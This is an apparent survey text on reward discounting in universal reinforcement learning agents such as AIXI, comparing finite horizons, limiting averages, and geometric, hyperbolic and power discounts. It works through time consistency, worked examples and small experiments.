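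*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* describes time inconsistency as a result of bad planning, in which an agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. The agent here makes this mistake every time it evaluates waiting, because it assumes that it will switch at the next step and then does not.

Moving windows are nevertheless common in practice. Chess programs often search to a fixed depth and estimate the value of the position they reach. Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because few strategic games reward endless delay. The designer of a universal agent cannot rely on this as a chess programmer can, because the rule that gives a reward of (k−1)/k has a very short program.

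### The limiting average

Ranking policies by their limiting average reward seems to avoid both a last step and a window, but the limit may not exist. Hutter's example is a reward sequence with doubling runs, 1, 00, 1111, 00000000 and so on. At the ends of the first six runs, the averages are 1, 1/3, 5/7, 1/3, 21/31 and 1/3. Each run is one step longer than all earlier runs combined, so the average ends up swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. If the runs grow by only one step at a time, as in 1, 00, 111, 0000, each run becomes small compared with the past and the average converges to 1/2.

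One could instead use the lower limit, which is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning. It exists for every sequence of bounded rewards and is 1/3 for Hutter's sequence. But there may still be no best policy. Suppose an agent that switches at step k earns (k−1)/k at that step and at every later step, while an agent that never switches earns 0. The limiting average is 0.9 for an agent that switches at step 10 and 0.99 for one that switches at step 100, and whenever an agent switches, it would have done better to switch later.

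Average reward does work well in the holiday example. An agent can work for one day and rest for one, then work for two and rest for four, then work for three and rest for nine, and so on. After 100 rounds it has spent 98.5 per cent of its days on holiday, and as the rounds continue its average reward converges to 1, the highest possible value. Maximising average reward can therefore lead to a good policy in this example, whereas the limit of the best finite-lifetime policies is the worst policy.

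In the original waiting example, however, every policy has an average reward of 0, because a single reward divided by an ever larger number of steps tends to 0. An agent that maximises the average therefore has no reason to collect the reward. For the same reason, an agent can waste any finite number of steps at the start without lowering its average, provided they do no lasting damage.

A finer measure, the differential gain, can recover some of these lost differences. It is the limit of the total reward minus what the agent would have received by earning its long-run average at every step. Suppose one agent earns 1 at every step, and another earns nothing for its first ten steps and 1 at every step after that. Both have a long-run average of 1, but their differential gains are 0 and −10. Hutter says this quantity is available in Markov decision processes with a single recurrent class, a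 set of states that the process eventually enters and whose members it keeps revisiting.

Outside such processes, the differential gain may not converge either. If rewards come in the runs 1, 00, 111, 0000 and so on, the average reward converges to 1/2. The total reward minus half the number of steps is 1/2, −1/2, 1 and −1 after the first four runs, and the swings keep growing. Hutter would accept an infinite differential gain, because it still ranks above any finite gain, but an oscillating one gives no ranking.

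### Hutter's infinite-horizon agent

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter proposes a limit that always gives the agent an action, even if no value converges. At step k, given the history so far, each possible lifetime has a best action. Hutter collects the actions that are best for some lifetime of at least m steps. As m grows, this set can lose actions but never gain any, and it is never empty. Since there are finitely many actions, at least one stays in the set for every m. The agent takes such an action, which is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes.

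If the best action is the same for all sufficiently long lifetimes, the construction selects that action. If the best action keeps changing, more than one action may remain, and the agent may take any of them. Hutter mentions using a fixed rule to choose, such as taking the first in alphabetical order.

The construction does not guarantee that the agent's actions fit together, because the action at step 1 may be best for one set of lifetimes and the action at step 2 for another. Consider an environment that pays nothing at steps 1 and 2. The agent first chooses left or right. If it goes left, it then chooses a or b. The total reward depends on its route and its lifetime:

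| Route | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then a | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Left, then b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

The pattern continues, with "left, then b" earning 1 at every odd step and the other two routes earning 0.5 at every step after the third. Going left is best for every odd lifetime, because the agent can continue with b. Once it has gone left, a is best for every even lifetime. The construction therefore allows "left, then a", and the agent takes this route because it comes first alphabetically. But going right earns 0.15 more than "left, then a" over any lifetime of three or more steps.

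The construction also doesn't prevent endless waiting. In the (k−1)/k example, waiting is the best action at step k for every lifetime longer than k. The limit therefore exists and gives waiting as the single best action at every step, so the agent never switches. Hutter calls an environment farsighted if the best action converges as the lifetime grows, and he acknowledges that even then the limit can make no sense.

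### Environments that allow the limit

The limit is harmless if an environment consists of independent episodes, such as a series of unconnected games. Hutter calls these environments factorizable. What the agent does in one game does not affect the rewards in later games, so those rewards add the same amount to the value of every action. If no game lasts more than 50 steps, the agent chooses the same action whether it plans 50 steps ahead or a million.

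The universal prior does not have this property, even if the true environment does. An agent that is unsure which environment it is in can learn something in one episode that it can use in all later ones. Suppose each step is a separate episode and a safe action always earns 1/2. A risky action always earns 1 in one possible environment and 0 in the other, and the agent gives the first a probability of 0.01. If the agent knew which environment it was in, its best action would not depend on its lifetime. Because it does not know, it can try the risky action once and then keep to whichever action is better. Over m steps this earns 0.01 · m + 0.99 · (m−1)/2 on average, compared with m/2 for always playing safe, so trying the risky action is worthwhile only if m is greater than 99.

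If the risky action pays off with probability p instead, the threshold is 1/p − 1. A universal prior includes hypotheses with arbitrarily small probabilities, so no finite lifetime exceeds every such threshold.

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, raises another difficulty with an infinite horizon. The proof that the universal prior's predictions approach the true probabilities covers a limited number of steps ahead and applies once the agent's past is much longer than its horizon, which never happens if the horizon is infinite. Hutter suggests that rewards in the distant future may act like random noise and affect the present choice less and less, and he reports a proof of this for factorizable environments.

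He conjectures, but does not prove, that AIXI behaves correctly in the infinite limit if its environment is "weakly separable". He uses the term loosely for environments where, for example, the agent's share of wrong decisions goes to zero or the best action converges as the lifetime grows. The holiday example may lie outside this class because its rewards depend on actions in the distant past.

Hutter also suggests that the best action may converge as the lifetime m grows, without any special construction. For some universal computers it does not, even at the first step. In one example environment, the first action decides all later rewards. After action 1, the rewards are 1, 00, 1111 and so on, in alternating blocks that double in length. After action 0, the 1s and 0s are swapped. Over 7 steps, action 1 earns 5 and action 0 earns 2. Over 15 steps the totals are 5 and 10, and over 31 steps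 they are 21 and 10. The best first action therefore keeps switching as the lifetime grows.

We can choose a universal computer on which the one-bit program 0 produces this environment and every other program must begin with ten ones. This environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have at most 1/1024. At the end of each run, the better action leads by about m/3 in this environment, which contributes about m/6 to its lead in expected reward. The other environments can offset at most m/1024 of that, so AIXI's best first action also keeps switching as m grows. With a different universal computer, the best first action may converge, so the limiting behaviour of undiscounted AIXI can depend on this arbitrary choice.

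### Averaging over possible lifetimes

A designer who does not know the lifetime may still be able to assign probabilities to it. A reward at step k counts only if the agent is still running then, so if the agent's actions do not affect how long it runs, the reward's weight in the expected total is the probability of reaching step k. For example, if lifetimes of one, two and three steps are equally likely, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Uncertainty about the lifetime produces a discount even though the agent values early and late rewards equally.

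The weights always add up to the expected lifetime, which is 2 in this example, so the discount is summable exactly when the expected lifetime is finite. An agent that is certain to stop eventually can still have an infinite expected lifetime. If the probability of reaching step k is 1/k, it falls to zero, but the expected lifetime is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which diverges. A constant reward of 1 then has an infinite expected total. If the agent instead has the same probability γ < 1 of surviving each step, the weights shrink by a factor of γ at each step. This is the geometric discount, the standard choice in reinforcement learning.

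## The case for geometric discounting, and which discounts keep an agent consistent

The geometric discount γ^k needs no last step and gives every policy a finite value if rewards are bounded. However, its effective horizon never changes, and a universal agent may face tasks that need a longer one. Discounts that tie each weight to a particular time step also keep an agent from abandoning its own plans, although geometric discounting is often defended as the only kind that does. It is the only kind among discounts whose weights depend on how far away a reward is.

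### One trade-off for every age

The weight that remains from step k on is Γ_k = γ^k/(1−γ). Dividing by it gives

V_k = (1−γ) · E[r_k + γ·r_(k+1) + γ²·r_(k+2) + ...].

The weights inside the brackets no longer depend on k, so a reward d steps away counts γ^d times as much as the same reward now, however old the agent is. Legg and Hutter calculate that with γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is 100 steps away.

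The designer only has to choose γ, but this choice can decide which of two agents is better. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 at every step with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2 per step, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads by 936 to 900. The first agent's discounted value is 0.9 for every γ. If the second earns exactly 0.2 at each exploring step, its value is 0.2 + 0.8·γ^80, which is 0.21 for γ = 0.95, 0.56 for γ = 0.99 and 0.94 for γ = 0.999. The second agent is better only if γ is above about 0.998.

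Geometric discounting also simplifies the Bellman equation. For a known reward sequence, it is V_k = (1−γ)·r_k + γ·V_(k+1), with the same two coefficients at every step. In a Markov decision process, the best action then depends only on the current state, so an algorithm can store one value per state. Under other discounts, the coefficients can change with k, and the best action in a given state may depend on the agent's age. This advantage matters less for a universal agent, which assigns values to whole histories, because a history's length already gives the agent's age.

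### A constant chance of ending

Lattimore and Hutter also justify the geometric discount by a constant chance of survival. With γ = 0.95, the agent has a 5 per cent chance of ending at each step. An agent that is running now will receive 20 rewards on average, including the present one, and its chance of still running drops below one half after 14 steps.

These two numbers match two common measures of the horizon. The effective horizon is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), rounded up to a whole step. For γ = 0.95 this is 0.693/0.0513 = 13.5, which rounds up to 14. Legg and Hutter use 1/(1−γ), which is 20 for the same γ. If γ is a survival probability, the effective horizon is the median remaining lifetime and 1/(1−γ) is the mean. Neither changes with age, so an agent that has run for a million steps has the same expected remaining lifetime as a new one.

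This is realistic only if the risk is constant and known. Suppose an agent's hardware is equally likely to be a poor model, which has a 10 per cent chance of failing at each step, or a good one, which has a 1 per cent chance. At the start, the agent's chance of surviving the next step is 94.5 per cent. Only 0.5 per cent of poor machines last for 50 steps, but 60.5 per cent of good ones do, so a machine that has lasted that long is almost certainly good, and its chance of surviving the next step is 98.9 per cent. No single γ can match the survival chances at both ages. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) extends the survival interpretation to other distributions of the end time and derives equations for the best policy in continuous time.

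### The objection to a fixed horizon

Hutter objects that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. A horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. He adds that for any γ below 1, an agent choosing between slot machines can settle permanently on a worse one.

The problem arises in a simple family of tasks where the agent can take a reward of 0.01 now or wait n steps for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.95 it takes the 0.01 whenever n is 90 or more, and with γ = 0.999 whenever n is 4,603 or more. A short program can generate each of these tasks unless n is very complex, so the universal prior gives many of them substantial weight.

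The best reply is that the designer can choose a higher γ. The effective horizon is 69 steps for γ = 0.99, 693 for γ = 0.999 and 6,932 for γ = 0.9999, and it has no upper limit. Hutter agrees that the defect shrinks as γ approaches 1. A designer who knows roughly how long an agent's tasks take can therefore choose a suitable γ. This does not help a universal agent, because no single γ is high enough for every task. Legg and Hutter object similarly to using geometric discounting in a definition of intelligence, because they think it merely turns the question of how to weigh near and distant rewards into a free parameter.

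Taking the limit as γ approaches 1 is not a safe way to remove the parameter. In the waiting example with the reward (k−1)/k, the best step to switch is 5 for γ = 0.95, 32 for γ = 0.999 and about 100 for γ = 0.9999. In the limit the agent never switches, just as when its lifetime goes to infinity.

Hutter notes that an agent cannot raise γ as it ages and stay consistent. Suppose an agent uses γ = 0.95 at step 1 and γ = 0.99 at step 100. At step 100 it must choose between a reward of 0.97 immediately and a reward of 1 at step 101. At step 1 it plans to take the 0.97, because 0.97 is more than 0.95 · 1. At step 100 it has learned nothing new, but it now waits for the 1, because 0.99 · 1 is more than 0.97.

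### Plans that an agent later rejects

An agent is time-consistent if it rejects an earlier plan only when it has new information. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) examined this for a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and can revise the plan later. He distinguished two reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because the day is near or because it is their birthday. The first reason grows stronger as the day approaches, while the second stays the same.

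People often reverse their preferences as a reward comes closer. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) cites evidence that many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic discounting can produce such reversals. It gives a reward d steps away the weight 1/(1+κd), where κ controls how fast the weights fall.

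With κ = 1, consider a choice between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 one step later:

| Steps until the 10 is available | Present value of the 10 | Present value of the 15 | Preferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 15 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 15 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 15 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | tie |
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

The agent plans to wait for the 15, but takes the 10 when it becomes available. The reversal occurs because the weight halves between delays of zero and one step, but falls only from 1/11 to 1/12 between delays of ten and eleven steps.

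Weights tied to the absolute time step cannot cause this reversal. Suppose the 10 is available at step 11 and the 15 at step 12, and these steps have weights w_11 and w_12. The agent prefers the 15 if 15·w_12 is greater than 10·w_11, that is, if w_12/w_11 is greater than 2/3. This comparison does not depend on the agent's current step, so the agent has the same preference at step 1 and at step 11.

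Under the quadratic discount 1/(k(k+1)), the ratio w_12/w_11 is 11/13, or about 0.85, so the agent prefers the 15 at step 12 to the 10 at step 11 no matter how far ahead it considers the choice. Its patience does depend on the date of the rewards. If they came at steps 1 and 2, the ratio would be 1/3 and the agent would take the 10.

The geometric discount fits both descriptions. The delay weight γ^(t−k) equals γ^t divided by γ^k, and dividing every weight by the same number changes no comparison. Strotz proved that among weights that depend only on delay, only the geometric ones keep a plan consistent. He explained that for a plan to be consistent, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

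### Lattimore and Hutter's theorem

Lattimore and Hutter allow an agent to use a new list of weights at every age. Let d_k(t) be the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward at step t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in all environments exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d_k(t) = α_k · d_1(t) for all t ≥ k.

To stay consistent, the agent must keep the proportions of its original weights when it rescales them as it ages. The theorem also covers discounts without a finite total, as long as the expected value still to come approaches zero in the environments considered.

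Multiplying all future weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, which proves one half of the result. For the other half, suppose that the weights of two future steps are 2 and 1 at first, then change to 3 and 1. An environment can offer a choice between a reward of 0.4 at the earlier step and a reward of 1 at the later one. The agent prefers the later reward at first, by 1 to 0.8, but prefers the earlier reward after the weights change, by 1.2 to 1. Whenever the ratio of two weights changes, some pair of rewards reverses the agent's preference in this way.

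Strotz's result covers weights that depend only on the delay d, written f(d). At step 2 the agent is one step closer to every later reward than it was at step 1, so consistency requires f(d) = α_2 · f(d+1) for every d. Each weight must therefore be the same fraction of the one before, which makes the discount geometric. The hyperbolic weights 1/(1+d) are inconsistent because these fractions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.

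The theorem also provides a recipe for consistent discounts: choose any list of weights, attach them to absolute time steps, and never change their proportions. The value V_k used throughout universal reinforcement learning has this form, with α_k = 1/Γ_k. The common discounts compare as follows:

| Discount | Weight at step k of a reward at step t | Finite total? | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
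| Geometric | γ^t | yes | yes |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to the last step m, then 0 | yes | yes |
| Moving window | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | yes | no |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+κ(t−k)) | no | no |
| Power | t^(−β) with β > 1 | yes | yes |

Raising the hyperbolic weights to a power greater than 1 gives them a finite total, but does not make them consistent.

The agent in the hardware example is also consistent, even though it becomes more patient as it ages. If S(t) is the initial probability of surviving to step t, an agent that has reached step k should give a reward at step t the weight S(t)/S(k). This is the original weight S(t) multiplied by 1/S(k), as the theorem requires. The agent could foresee from the start that a machine that lasts 50 steps is probably a good one, so its later patience is part of its original plan.

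Geometric discounting is therefore only one of many consistent choices. It differs from the others in being independent of the agent's age. An agent with other absolute-time weights must keep track of its age. If someone resets its step counter from 100 to 1, its trade-offs can change and it may reject its old plan. Resetting a geometric agent's counter doesn't change its trade-offs.

Small departures from consistency cause only limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter compare the agent's original plan with what it does, judging both by the agent's weights at step 1. The loss from departing from the plan is at most the sum of the changes in the weights from one step to the next, plus the difference between the first and last lists of weights, plus an arbitrarily small error. Rounding errors in a geometric discount therefore cannot cause a large loss.

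The same bound applies to a planner that uses geometric weights but ignores everything more than H steps ahead. The planner loses at most about 2·γ^H of the highest possible value. With γ = 0.95, this is 1.2 per cent for H = 100, but for H = 10 it is over 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. For a moving window with equal weights, each step adds 1 to the bound, so the bound does not rule out endless waiting.

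### Agents that expect to change their minds

Strotz describes two strategies for an agent that knows its preferences will change. The agent can bind itself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast, or it can choose the best plan among those it will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning, knowing that temptation will be stronger in the evening.

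*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives an example in which a reward d steps away has weight 1/(1+d). The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the result and 0 for going home. If buying, exercising and enjoying the result happen at successive steps, the whole plan is at first worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. After buying, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home.

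An agent that does not foresee this gets −1, while one that does goes home at once and gets 0. An agent that could bind itself to exercise would get the plan's original value of 1, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1 in value for that ability.

Lattimore and Hutter treat such an agent as a series of players, one for each time step. Each player chooses one action and values the resulting rewards by its own weights. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a policy where, after any history, no player can do better by changing its own action if the others follow the policy. In a finite game, working backwards from the last step finds one.

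In their example, the first player can take a reward of 4 and end the game, or take 1 and let the second player move. The second player can take 3 at once, or take 1 and receive 3 at the next step. The first player gives the three steps the weights 2, 1 and 2, so ending the game is worth 8. Continuing is worth 5 if the second player takes the 3 at once and 9 if it waits. The second player gives the last two steps the weights 3 and 1, so taking the 3 at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 6. The first player foresees that the second will not wait, so it ends the game for a value of 8 rather than continuing for 5.

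If the second player's immediate reward were 1 instead of 3, it would wait, and the first player would continue and get 9. The first player therefore benefits when one of the second player's options gets worse. An agent that maximises a single weighted sum of rewards cannot benefit this way, because removing an option or lowering its reward cannot raise the maximum. Lattimore and Hutter use a random mixture of these two games to prove that no single list of weights can reproduce the equilibrium policy in general.

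They prove that an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many actions and observations and the expected future value tends to zero. But there may be several equilibria with different values. In a variant of the waiting example, switching at step k earns k/(k+1) and the agent has a moving window of two steps. A player does better to wait if the next player will switch, because the reward will be slightly larger, and to switch if the next player will wait, because any later reward lies outside the window. The players must therefore alternate between switching and waiting.

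In one equilibrium, the players at odd steps switch, and the agent earns 1/2 at step 1. In the other, the players at even steps switch, and it earns 2/3 at step 2. An agent that doesn't foresee its own delays earns zero. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the players should choose, although here the first player could select the better one by waiting. Lattimore and Hutter regard this ambiguity as another reason to use consistent discounts. The method also requires the agent to know all its future weights.

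### Experiments with general discounts

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) compares geometric, hyperbolic and power discounts in AIXIjs, a web-based simulator for universal agents. It uses AIμ, a version of AIXI that already knows its environment, so that learning does not affect the results.

The agent can take a reward of 4 at any step. Alternatively, it can follow a route that gives no reward for five steps and 1,000 at the sixth, and can then repeat it. In 200 steps, always taking the small reward earns 792 in total, and always following the route earns 33,000.

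The agent planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by sampling possible futures instead of checking them all. For the geometric and hyperbolic discounts, it used 10,000 samples and looked ten steps ahead. For the power discount, it used 100,000 samples, looked seven steps ahead and explored less. The experimenters counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the plan the agent had made one step earlier.

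| Discount | Parameter | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | 792 | 0 |
| Geometric | γ = 0.5 | not given; behaviour erratic | 0 |
| Geometric | γ from 0.6 to 1 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 1.0 to 1.6 | 792 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | 792 | 200 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 2.0 to 3.0 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Power | β = 1.01 | 15,412 | 0 |

The setting γ = 1 has no finite total weight and works here only because the planner stops after ten steps.

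With κ = 1.8, the hyperbolic agent procrastinated. At every step it planned to take the small reward once more and then follow the route to the reward of 1,000, so it never started on the route.

The power agent took only small rewards for about 100 steps. It then began to collect the large reward, at first with breaks for small ones, and by the end it always followed the route. Its total corresponds to 15 large rewards and 103 small ones. Lamont and colleagues attribute the change to the growing effective horizon, and they found no inconsistent actions.

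The results illustrate the theory, but the printed formulas do not explain all of them. A larger κ makes distant rewards count for less, so it should make the agent more short-sighted, but in the experiment it had the opposite effect. The formulas also imply that an exact planner with κ = 1.8 would not procrastinate, because starting on the route at once is worth 1,000/(1+5·1.8) = 100, while waiting one step is worth only 4 + 1,000/(1+6·1.8) = 89.

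With κ = 10, an exact planner would procrastinate. Starting at once is worth 1,000/51 = 19.6, waiting one step is worth 4 + 1,000/61 = 20.4, and waiting two steps is worth about 18.4. At every step, the agent would therefore plan to start at the next one, and so would never start. Hyperbolic discounting can cause the behaviour the experimenters observed, but not at the value of κ they report.

The early phase of the power run raises a similar problem. At step 1, the route is worth 1,000 · 6^(−1.01) = 164 under the printed weights, while six small rewards are together worth less than 10, so an exact planner would follow the route from the start. The agent's delay in doing so may come from the sampling planner or from a difference between the code and the printed formula, so the run is weak evidence about how a growing horizon affects behaviour.

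### Discounting in current practice

The standard formulation of reinforcement learning still uses a single geometric discount factor. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists three reasons for using one: it expresses a preference for earlier rewards, models an unknown end time, and reduces the errors and variance that distant rewards introduce into learning. The third reason can lead a designer to choose a lower γ than the task justifies. The paper considers a single factor too restrictive for many preferences over time and presents a time-consistent method for general discounts. This method reached high returns faster than an earlier time-inconsistent method by Fedus and colleagues.

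## The case for discounts that fall only slightly faster than 1/k

With a fixed lifetime or a geometric discount, the designer must decide in advance how far ahead the agent should look. If the discount falls more slowly than a geometric one, the horizon can grow as the agent ages. The discount weights must still have a finite sum, so the slowest rate at which they can fall is very close to 1/k.

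### Which weights have a finite total

The harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite total. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. The sum grows slowly, reaching only 14.4 after a million terms, but a reward of 1 at every step still has infinite value when weighted by 1/k.

The weights k^(-1-ε) have a finite sum for every ε > 0. The steps from 2^n to 2^(n+1) − 1 form a block of 2^n terms, none larger than 2^(-n(1+ε)), so each block adds at most 2^(-εn). These bounds form a geometric series with ratio 2^(-ε), which is less than 1, so the total is finite.

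The weights 1/(k ln² k), where ln is the natural logarithm, eventually fall more slowly than any of these powers. Their sum is also finite, because block n adds at most 2.1/n² and the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... converges. With only one logarithm, as in 1/(k ln k), the blocks shrink like 1/n and the sum diverges. Since ln 1 is zero, the formula 1/(k ln² k) has to start at k = 2, or the designer can replace k with k + 1. After a million steps, the 1/(k ln² k) discount has about 3 per cent of its total weight left, compared with a millionth for the quadratic discount 1/(k(k+1)).

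The literature uses the names inconsistently. Legg and Hutter call 1/k² "near-harmonic, or quadratic", while Hutter in 2006 reserved "harmonic", with an added sign for "approximately", for 1/(k ln² k). Clearer names are "power discount" for k^(-1-ε), "quadratic discount" for the case ε = 1, and "near-harmonic discount" for 1/(k ln² k). The forms 1/k² and 1/(k(k+1)) differ noticeably only in the first few steps, and the second has simpler sums.

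### How the horizons grow

The quadratic discount has an effective horizon of k because its tail sum is 1/k. Each weight 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so when the weights from k onward are added, every term except the first 1/k cancels.

For other power discounts, we can approximate the sum by an integral and get Γ_k ≈ k^(-ε)/ε. After h more steps, a fraction (1 + h/k)^(-ε) of this weight is left. Setting the fraction to one half gives

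h ≈ (2^(1/ε) − 1) · k.

The horizon is therefore still proportional to age, but the factor depends heavily on ε. It is 1 for ε = 1, 3 for ε = 0.5 and 1,023 for ε = 0.1.

For the near-harmonic discount, the integral gives Γ_k ≈ 1/ln k. This halves when ln k doubles, which happens at step k². The horizon is therefore about k² − k, or roughly k² when k is large.

The last column of the table gives the number of steps until only a tenth of the remaining weight is left:

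| Discount | Effective horizon at step 100 | Effective horizon at step 10,000 | Steps until a tenth is left, from step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 14 | 14 | 45 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 693 | 693 | 2,302 |
| Quadratic | 100 | 10,000 | 900 |
| Power, ε = 0.5 | about 300 | about 30,000 | about 9,900 |
| Power, ε = 0.1 | about 102,000 | about 10 million | about 10^12 |
| Near-harmonic | about 9,800 | about 100 million | about 10^20 |

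At step 100, the power discount with ε = 0.1 has a longer horizon than the near-harmonic one. The near-harmonic horizon overtakes it at about step 1,000.

The last column shows a practical drawback of slow discounts. With rewards between 0 and 1, a planner must look ahead until only a tenth of the weight is left to estimate every policy's value to within 0.1. For a geometric discount, this is about three times the effective horizon. For the near-harmonic discount at step 100, it is 10^20 steps, which would take an agent more than three million years at a million steps per second. An idealised agent such as AIXI can plan that far, but a real planner would have to guess the value of most of the future.

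### What a growing horizon achieves

A growing horizon partly answers Hutter's objection that every fixed horizon is too short for some task. In the earlier choice between 0.01 now and 1 after n steps, an agent with γ = 0.95 never waits more than 89 steps. With the quadratic discount, an agent waits up to 12 steps if it faces this choice at step 1, up to 904 steps at step 100 and about 90,000 steps at step 10,000. For every n, the agent will wait n steps once it is old enough. But an agent that meets the task too early still takes the 0.01, and it may never get another chance.

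Under the slowest discounts in the table, however, the agent waits much less time than its effective horizon suggests. At step 100, the power discount with ε = 0.1 has a horizon of about 102,000 steps, but the agent waits at most about 6,500 steps for the reward of 1. With the near-harmonic discount, it waits at most about 3,100. The effective horizon depends on the total weight of many future steps, whereas a single reward gets the weight of only one. Under both discounts, that weight at least halves whenever the step number doubles. Even with weights of exactly 1/k, the agent would wait at most 9,900 steps here.

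For the same reason, a slow discount does not make a young agent patient. In the waiting example with the reward (k−1)/k, the best time to switch under every power discount is step 2, which earns 1/2. Under a geometric discount with γ = 0.95, the best time is step 5, which earns 0.8.

Slow discounts help more when patience brings a lasting improvement. Suppose an agent at step k earns 0.9 per step, but could instead explore for n steps, earning 0.2 per step, and then earn 1 per step forever. Under the quadratic discount, the n exploring steps hold n/(k+n) of the remaining weight, so exploring is worthwhile if n is less than k/7. At step 100, the agent would therefore accept 14 steps of exploration, compared with about 90 under the near-harmonic discount, about 280 under the power discount with ε = 0.1, and only 2 under the geometric discount with γ = 0.95. This limit grows with k under all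 of these discounts except the geometric one.

### The argument from scale

Hutter's main argument for power discounts is that the designer does not have to choose a time scale in advance, such as a lifetime m or a geometric horizon 1/(1−γ). In 2000, he called these discounts "scale invariant". The relative weight of two rewards depends only on the ratio of their step numbers. With weights of 1/k², for example, a reward at step 200 counts a quarter as much as the same reward at step 100, and a reward at step 2,000 counts a quarter as much as the same reward at step 1,000.

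Among weights that fall steadily, only powers of k have this property exactly. The near-harmonic discount comes close. A reward at step 200 has 38 per cent of the weight of one at step 100, and a reward at step 2,000 has 41 per cent of the weight of one at step 1,000.

Scale invariance matters if the length of a step is arbitrary. Suppose a faster processor lets an agent act ten times a second instead of once. With γ = 0.95, its effective horizon shrinks from 14 seconds to 1.4 seconds unless the designer raises γ. With the quadratic discount, an agent that has run for 100 seconds has a horizon of 100 seconds at either speed.

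Power discounts attach each weight to an absolute time step, so the horizon can grow without making the agent inconsistent. The agent becomes more farsighted because the weights fall proportionally more slowly at later steps. Under the quadratic discount, delaying a reward by one step reduces its weight by two thirds at step 1, but by only about 2 per cent at step 100.

Hutter also finds the growing horizon intuitively appealing because it resembles how people plan. He suggests that people aged k years usually plan no more than about k years ahead, and Legg and Hutter repeat the comparison. None of these papers offers evidence for it, and it fits childhood better than old age. A ten-year-old may rarely think beyond the age of 20, but few 80-year-olds plan for the age of 160. People know roughly how long they can live, so in later life their horizon is more like that of an agent with a fixed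 lifetime.

In 2000, Hutter thought that scale-invariant discounting might be good enough for every practical purpose, but he was uncomfortable on theoretical grounds with limiting the agent's horizon from the start. The quadratic discount gives a new agent a horizon of one step and puts half of its total weight on the first reward.

### Deriving the discount from an unknown risk

A growing horizon can also follow from uncertainty about how long the agent will survive. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) considers a recipient who faces a constant risk, of unknown size, of losing a reward. He uses this to explain why experimental subjects behave as if the risk fell as the delay grew.

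Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, restate the argument for reinforcement learning. If the risk per unit of time is λ, the agent survives for a time t with probability e^(-λt). This is a geometric discount with γ = e^(-λ). If the agent is unsure of λ and has a prior density p(λ), its overall chance of surviving is the average

S(t) = ∫ p(λ) · e^(-λt) dλ.

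With an exponential prior with mean κ, the average is exactly the hyperbolic discount, 1/(1+κt). The same reasoning applies to loans. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* notes that a lender should charge interest in line with the borrower's risk of default. A lender who does not know this risk should average over its possible values.

The exponential prior belongs to a larger family, the gamma distributions, whose densities are proportional to λ^(α−1) · e^(-βλ). The shape α controls how the density behaves near zero, and the mean risk is α/β. To find the chance of survival, we multiply the density by e^(-λt), which simply replaces β with β + t. The total of λ^(α−1) · e^(-bλ) over all λ is proportional to b^(-α), so the average is

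S(t) = ((β+t)/β)^(-α) = (1 + t/β)^(-α).

This discount is a power of time. Weitzman (2009), in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, uses the name "gamma discounting" for a related approach to long-term problems such as climate change. In that approach, uncertainty about the discount rate produces a rate that declines over time.

The following table compares three beliefs with the same average risk of 0.05 per step:

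| Belief about the risk | Survives 20 steps | Survives 100 steps | Survives 1,000 steps | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0 | 20 steps |
| Gamma, α = 2, β = 40 | 44% | 8% | 0.15% | 40 steps |
| Exponential (α = 1, β = 20) | 50% | 17% | 2% | infinite |

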